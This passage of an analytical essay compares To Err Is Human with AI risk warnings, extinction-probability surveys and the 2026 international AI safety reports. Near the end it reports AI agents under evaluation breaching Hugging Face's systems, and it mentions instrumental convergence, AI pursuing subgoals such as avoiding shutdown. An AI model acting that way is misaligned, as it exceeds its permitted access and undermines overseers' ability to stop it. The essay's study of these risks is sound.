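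Most of the people who replied wanted to slow a race between companies. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to hold back, some wanted regulators to act, and nearly all wanted the public to take notice. A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, much as the letter's critics did.

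Two of them also made criticisms of university teaching that are not in the letter. Chuck Anderson, a machine learning researcher at Colorado State University, said that many courses taught students only to apply ready-made deep learning software, without the details of how it works. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, wanted technical schools to require some philosophy.

The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is biased, since they heard only from signatories willing to answer. It still shows that the list of names was weaker evidence than it looked, because people could sign out of fear of extinction, dislike of Silicon Valley's habits or just a wish for more debate. The reviewers in the hospital studies often disagreed too, but they all answered the same questions about the same kind of record.

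### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of a similar scale. A short preamble explains that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The Center wanted to make that easier and to show how many people shared the concern.

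Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the statement short because he thought a longer one could bury its main message and people might object to small details (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The pause letter had just run into both problems.

The short statement attracted people who had not signed the letter. More than 350 people signed at first, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also notes that the signatories included people who wrote the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning, but no leader from Meta. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

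The Center got this breadth by leaving out almost everything that a reader could test or act on. The sentence gives no evidence, date or probability, does not explain how extinction might happen, and assigns no task to anyone. Surveys and forecasts have tried to supply a probability. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies. *To Err Is Human*, by contrast, named who was to act and set a target with a deadline. The pause letter clearly failed in its main demand, because the laboratories kept training, but it is much harder to think of an event that would show whether the world had made extinction risk a priority.

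Critics suspected that the extinction statement's vagueness suited the companies. Meyer argued that it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options. Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause, but he later signed the one-sentence statement, which had no technical detail. Bender called the warning a monster story that "AI bros" told to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

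The executives certainly gave up little by signing, but what they stood to gain is poor evidence of why they signed. The charge also does not fit many of the other signatories. Hinton had just left Google so that he could talk more freely about the risks, and dozens of others were professors, some of them in climate science or nuclear policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the related claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

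### Did talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate problems such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

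Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people considered these harms more likely than catastrophe. The main sign that catastrophe headlines distracted readers from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those readers rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

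This is good evidence that people can worry about both things at once. But Bender and her co-authors were mainly concerned with what regulators and companies do, and a few headlines cannot show which research gets funded or which problems a government takes up first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, also concludes that the effects on agendas, funding and regulators are still an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

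### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Hurst noted in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (2023) that more companies had joined the race, and that Meta had released Llama 2 and Anthropic had presented Claude 2. A year after the letter, its organizer, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Peter Reiner, one of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study, thought the letter had slowed them a little but admitted that nobody could know.

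Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that the letter's authors had damaged their credibility with AI developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. Hoffman had a commercial interest in the matter, but the authors did need developers to carry out the pause. Some companies later made conditional promises to pause. In July 2026, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's latest safety ratings had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments.

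### What politicians did

The texts had more visible effects in politics. Tegmark told China Daily (2023) that a key goal of the letter was to bring policymaking and regulation into the mainstream conversation, and by that standard it did well. A hearing in the US Senate cited it, according to Hurst. Three politicians' texts from 2023 refer directly to one of the two warnings:

- In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the European Union's AI Act answered the pause letter. They rejected its "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, and called for a global summit.
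- In September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole extinction statement in her annual address. She proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change.
- In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted it as well. He announced an AI Safety Institute and said he would propose an expert panel on the science of AI at the coming summit at Bletchley Park. The International AI Safety Report grew out of that proposal.

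Sunak took the statement seriously because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Clinton had responded to an estimate of lives lost, whereas Sunak was responding to the standing of the signatories. The new institute was to study the present harms of bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks.

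### How much of this did the two texts cause?

The quotations show that politicians had read the texts, but not that they would have acted differently without them. In their reply to the letter, the members of the European Parliament wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them to reconsider their work. They were already negotiating the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose models since the first proposal. The reply is good evidence that the letter added pressure for a summit and for rules on foundation models, but weaker evidence that the letter was necessary for either. Similarly, Sunak's government had put £100 million into an AI taskforce before he gave his speech.

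The Future of Life Institute goes further in its own accounts. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and lists congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the AI Act. Aguirre's list a year later adds President Biden's executive order on AI and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley. All of these came after the letter, but they also came after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave politicians their own reasons to pay attention.

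The effect on public opinion is just as hard to isolate. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future, but the poll ended before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement cannot have affected the result. Axios thought that the pause letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, which is plausible but is a journalist's judgment.

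A before-and-after comparison like the one Stelfox and colleagues made for *To Err Is Human* would work badly here. The letter came four months after ChatGPT's release and the statement came ten weeks after the letter, so a jump in articles or grants during 2023 could be due to any of the three.

### A successor in 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, about AI that would far surpass human abilities. It has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The signatories call for a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build them safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This ban avoids one weakness of the 2023 demand because it would not expire after six months. But the signatories did not define how to establish scientific agreement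 or public support, and neither condition depends on measuring the harm that AI has already done.

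## Can a probability of extinction do the work of a count of deaths?

The 2023 warnings gave no number for the danger. The nearest substitute comes from surveys that ask specialists how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. A typical answer is 5%, which, treated as an expected death toll, is far more deaths than anyone has attributed to hospitals.

### What AI researchers answered

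The largest survey of this kind is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 Katja Grace's team wrote to people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 for taking part, and kept the invitations vague so that people with strong views on risk would not be likelier to answer. Respondents to the questions on extinction each got one of three versions:

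| What is the probability that… | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes this? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet its median was twice as high. Adding a limit of 100 years didn't change the median. Many respondents probably picked a round number that felt right.

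Wording had a larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

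It also matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the first question before an event on the subject, but these people had chosen to attend.

### Experts against practiced forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups of participants as experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants explained their forecasts in writing and could earn money by persuading others. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

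The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

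The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat preventing extinction as a priority. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. But forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to their views on extinction, so it doesn't help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

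In a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the skeptical group gave 0.12%, a more than 150-fold difference.

### The panels of 2026

The Institute now questions a standing panel of experts every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026, when the question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses so fast that machines match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

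The panel also forecast something much easier to check, an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, an even chance of happening by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Another group of experts gave far higher numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. The areas include fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, so these experts presumably had much smaller catastrophes in mind than the death of a tenth of humanity. A reader could not tell this from the two sets of percentages alone.

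### From a probability to expected deaths

A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 400 million deaths. This is about 4,000 times the upper estimate of deaths in *To Err Is Human* and 9,000 times the lower one.

The gap between the two figures is smaller when both cover the same length of time. The hospital deaths were annual, whereas the respondents to Grace's third question gave 5% for a whole century. Spread over 100 years, 400 million deaths come to 4 million a year, about 40 times the 98,000, and the hospital figure covered only one country. The expected number of deaths should be lower still, since the question included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

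The result also depends on whose probability is used. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives 30 million deaths, and the worried group's 20% gives 1.6 billion. Even the skeptical group's 0.12% gives nearly 10 million, or roughly 125,000 a year until 2100. Anyone who accepts the multiplication therefore has to rank AI alongside medical error or far above it, whichever of these probabilities they use.

However, the figure of 400 million is an expected number of deaths, not a count. It is the average of two outcomes, a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that everybody does, and in neither case would the number of dead be 400 million.

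### Why the smaller number did more

The count of hospital deaths also rested on disputed judgments, but those judgments were based on patients' records, so critics who got a different answer could explain why. Two researchers who put the probability of extinction at 5% and 0.1% have no such records to consult.

Estimates of deaths from medical error also came to vary widely, from the newspapers' 5,000 to James's 440,000. The highest is nearly 90 times the lowest, a gap not much narrower than the one between the two groups of forecasters. But most of that gap emerged after politicians and hospitals had begun to act, whereas estimates of extinction risk were already far apart when the 2023 warnings appeared.

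The most important difference is probably that the count of deaths came with specific problems to correct, such as concentrated drugs on hospital wards, and the probability of extinction did not. A machine learning lecturer who accepts the 5% figure does not learn from it which method is dangerous, which past project went wrong or what students should do differently.

The respondents to Grace's survey seem to have been in this position. Some 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field. This is the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want and not just what they literally ask for. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on alignment now than on other problems in AI.

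### Should policy rest on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it should not, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and nobody can justify these probabilities. They consider three ways to do so:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past events are similar enough to extinction by AI.
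- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid, which they have never seen, from thousands of small impacts and some physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.
- **Track record.** People might trust a forecaster who has often been right, but ordinary forecasts cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Because their forecasts differ only on very unlikely events, and then only slightly, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could report a one-in-a-million risk as 1% for a whole career without anyone noticing.

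Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. An inflated figure could do a lot of damage, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

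The main reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and that doing nothing also relies on an estimate that the risk is small. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning.

Governments also cannot wait for a count of deaths when the harm is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late. A count of deaths so far would not settle the matter either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

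Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are not fit for a cost-benefit calculation. When the inputs range from 0.12% to 20%, the result depends largely on which expert is chosen. Two of the tournament's organizers had anticipated this problem. Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people could act on.

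But Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that conclusion either. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. They also trusted superforecasters more than AI experts, but the superforecasters turned out to be worse at predicting AI progress.

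The reply also has gaps. Governments may need an estimate, but that doesn't make any of the available ones good. Tracking whose forecasts were right works for AI progress but has so far failed for extinction. The irreversibility of extinction is a good reason to act before anyone can count the dead, but it doesn't establish what to do. To decide that, a government would need to know how much a given measure lowers the risk, which a single probability of extinction doesn't provide. Records of near misses might supply some of that information.

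Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a middle position, that policymakers should ask experts for a probability of catastrophe but also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. They might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance. An expert who says 0.1% and another who says 25% may find the evidence for catastrophe equally strong, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

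These questions are better, and closer to what the hospital reviewers had to answer. But the answers are still opinions, and the result depends on how they are combined. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Their combined confidence ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on the method and on whether their remaining doubt is treated as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe.

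### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement is about how to reason. According to Lohn, the worried group in the 22-person project gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The skeptics distrusted long arguments and expected sweeping changes to come slowly.

Another possible reason is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, two-thirds of them academic researchers, the group that supplies most university teachers of machine learning. Some 63% of the whole sample, and 70% of the academics, had at most heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched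 off. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

People who knew the safety literature tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

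Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Grace's team had the same difficulty interpreting their finding that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship program.

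Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Each participant read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read. Reading one short passage is a weak test, but four months of debate in the tournament had not changed views much more.

This matters less for teaching than it might seem, because 77% of Field's sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the academics agreed about as strongly as the rest. But many of the academics did not know the material well enough to teach it. Medical schools were also short of faculty trained to teach patient safety.

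## What does the International AI Safety Report measure, and what does it leave unmeasured?

Of the four candidates, the International AI Safety Report most resembles *To Err Is Human* in form, because experts with official backing summarize existing studies for policymakers. Most of its many numbers measure how capable AI systems are or how many people use them, and very few measure harm.

### Origin, authors and review

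Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. After an interim version, the first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of an AI summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Bengio's team then began publishing shorter "key updates" between editions. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says the update found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked. The second and latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

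More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the panel's members. The United States is not among the 29, although many of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft and so could comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

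The contributors hold different views on AI risk. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell but also Narayanan, and Kapoor was one of the writers. Narayanan and Kapoor had both rejected probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy. Bengio and colleagues give no such probability in their section on loss of control. They report that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

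The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. The stated reason is that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is weakest. Injuries from these risks are also the least likely to have been counted, so the shortage of harm figures is partly a result of this choice of scope.

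### Capability

Many of the figures come from tests of what AI systems can do. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by the American defense research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the security flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted. The executive summary doesn't mention that the flaws were planted. It describes the result as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds like a much larger achievement. The organizers could calculate the percentage only because they had planted the flaws themselves. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in the software that hospitals or banks use, so nobody can tell from the 77% how many of those an attacker would find.

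Other tests cover biology, persuasion and programming. One model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. In an experiment with trivia questions, people's beliefs about the right answer shifted by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

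Results like these meet some of the standards suggested by the dispute over hospital deaths. The number of questions or flaws is known, the scoring follows a stated procedure, and other researchers can often repeat the work. But no one is injured in these tests, and estimating harm from a test score takes several more steps.

Biological weapons are the clearest example. A high score on virology questions matters only if access to the model helps someone make a weapon. Researchers can test this with an "uplift study", which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Weapons treaties and security laws limit what researchers can ask participants to do, so they often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a more recent one found a substantial benefit. According to Bengio and colleagues,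 the main gap in the evidence on biological weapons is how to estimate risk from a model's demonstrated capabilities.

### Use

The best-known usage figure is 700 million weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, up from 200 million a year earlier. This number could in principle serve as a denominator, as the 33.6 million hospital admissions did in *To Err Is Human*, but it is less useful. An admission is a single episode with a medical record, while a weekly user may have asked for one recipe or talked to the chatbot for hours every night.

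By OpenAI's count, about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert into roughly 490,000 people. Another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about a million people at the same number of users.

These figures are among the closest the 2026 edition comes to a rate of harm, but they count ChatGPT users in distress rather than people harmed by ChatGPT. The equivalent for the New York researchers would have been a count of hospital patients who were ill, whether or not their care had harmed them. To assess cause, researchers would need to know the rate of such crises among similar people who don't use chatbots, or have reviewers examine individual cases. The International AI Safety Report says there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health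 problem. It also notes that outside researchers have little access to data on real conversations, which makes figures like OpenAI's hard to check.

### Harm

A few of the studies measured losses. Three months after a group of clinicians began using AI to help spot tumors, their ability to spot tumors without AI had fallen by about 6%. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online labor platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. These settings are narrow, though, and national studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment.

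Other figures come close to measuring harm but don't. In one study, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, but an answer can injure someone only if somebody acts on it. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but that share would stay the same if the numbers of videos and victims both doubled. A ten-country survey about sexual deepfakes is a rare case in which the results are shares of people rather than of answers or videos.

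The International AI Safety Report says of scams, blackmail and fake sexual images that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". It adds that most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which collect individual cases, "rather than systematic measurement or population-level studies". Victims and defrauded companies often stay silent out of embarrassment, so a database can miss many cases. A rise in the number of entries may also reflect more reporting rather than more cases.

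Even where the harm is easy to see, it is hard to tell whether AI contributed to it. The 2026 edition cites a 32% rise in identity-based cyberattacks in the first half of 2025 and says AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfake fraud. For cyberattacks in general, it says that better detection could explain part of the increase. The judgment about phishing may well be right, but it is about a trend, whereas the doctors in New York had to decide what had happened to each patient.

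To estimate preventable deaths from chatbots' medical advice with the Institute of Medicine's formula, researchers would need the number of health conversations, the share with a harmful answer, the share of those answers that led to a death, and the share of those deaths that were preventable. They have rough figures for the first two at best, and the questions in a study may not resemble what people usually ask. The 2026 edition doesn't include the other two figures.

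### The evidence gaps

The International AI Safety Report discusses evidence gaps in each section on a risk. For reliability, meaning how far AI systems work as intended, Bengio and colleagues say that evaluations of AI agents are few and follow no common standard. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release. Researchers have studied older kinds of software agents for years, but it is unclear how much of that work applies to agents built on language models. There is also little evidence on how agents fail when they work with one another. The reliability section describes documented harms, including medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses, but does not estimate how common any of them is.

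The missing evidence on loss of control is about the future. Researchers lack detailed accounts of how it might happen and estimates of how uncertain those accounts are. They do not know what level of capability should trigger compulsory precautions, or how different capabilities would combine. The evidence is also too weak to show whether the behavior of today's systems in laboratories will become dangerous. Even excellent incident records could not settle that question, though records of near misses would help.

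Human autonomy, people's ability to think and decide for themselves, is hard to measure because researchers have not agreed on what it means when people deal with AI. They therefore cannot agree on when it has been reduced. They also have few long-term studies and little access to companies' data on conversations. *To Err Is Human* dealt with injuries that were easier to identify, such as a longer hospital stay or a disability at discharge.

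### The UN panel's report

The United Nations has its own scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, a few days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The panel plans to have its next annual report ready for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

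The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers more ground than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, children and the languages that AI handles poorly, but it has no mandate to discuss military uses. Like the safety report, it measures capability and use better than harm. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. For harm, the panel mostly gives examples and counts without denominators, such as 82 deepfakes of public figures that researchers found in 38 countries over one year.

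The report's wording on deaths varies. The executive summary links sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear, to mental health incidents "including documented deaths". The later section on mental health says court cases *allege* that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. A death can be well documented while its cause is still in dispute, and the panel describes no procedure for deciding whether a chatbot caused a death.

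The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about several subjects, including the effects of AI on jobs and whether rules for AI work in practice. It says researchers have snapshots of AI's effects on individuals and society, such as case studies and documented harms, but do not know how those effects build up. It wants systems monitored after release through incident reports, users' reports and anonymized data on use. Such monitoring could provide some of the information that hospital records provided in medicine, but AI companies have no common standard for analyzing such data while protecting privacy.

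The agreement between the two reports is weaker support than it seems, because they are not fully independent. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, two other panel members were senior advisers on the Safety Report's 2026 edition, and the panel cites that edition repeatedly.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appear to disagree about loss of control. In the report's February edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said in a press release for the panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment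 that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The two sources differ partly because they define the term differently. The February edition reserves it for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and people did stop this incident. The panel includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Anyone counting cases of loss of control would first have to choose between these definitions.

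### Comparison with To Err Is Human

| | To Err Is Human | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official standing | Private institute with a congressional charter | Mandate from the governments at Bletchley | Mandate from the UN General Assembly |
| Method | Synthesis of existing studies | Synthesis of existing studies | Synthesis of existing studies |
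| Headline figure for harm | 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year | None | None |
| Recommendations | Many | None, as a matter of policy | No prescriptions, under its mandate |
| Target | Half as many errors within five years | None | None |
| Who was to act | Congress, states, regulators, purchasers, professional societies and others | Policymakers in general, with no assigned tasks | UN member states, with no assigned tasks |

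The AI reports have stronger official standing than To Err Is Human, and all three documents summarize other people's research. But the Institute of Medicine could extrapolate a national death toll from the two hospital studies, while Bengio's writers had no similar studies to work from. Even if they had written a more dramatic summary, it could not have included an honest death toll.

The missing recommendations, target and assigned tasks are another matter, because the writers chose to leave them out.

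### The evidence dilemma and the lack of recommendations

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes a long time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The UN panel describes the same dilemma and adds that the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

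Data on medical error also went out of date, but more slowly. The New York records from 1984 were still useful in 1999 because many of the same hazards remained in hospitals. A careful count of chatbot mistakes from 2023 would now describe systems that few people use.

Some of the evidence already exists inside companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private, so time alone will not make it available. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A rule on access to data might solve this problem.

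The International AI Safety Report is meant to support policymaking but makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN panel must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which it hopes will keep its findings useful across regions and changes of government. There is a good case for such restraint. China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom all nominated advisers to the report, and they would be unlikely to agree on a list of laws. A demand can also draw attention away from the evidence for it, as happened when many critics of the pause letter argued about the six months it proposed.

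A further reason is that nobody knows what to recommend for some of the risks. The Institute of Medicine told hospitals to adopt medication practices that had already been proven. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses, and that alignment is still an open scientific problem. The UN panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but the people who use them rarely measure whether they work. Without a known good practice, it is hard to say which harms were preventable.

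*To Err Is Human* owed much of its political effect to its recommendations. Clinton could endorse them within three months, and Leape could later complain about slow progress because the report had set a target. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so no government can be criticized for failing to carry them out. It also doesn't say whether acting too early or too late would be worse, so ministers can cite its "evidence dilemma" whether they want to regulate now or wait.

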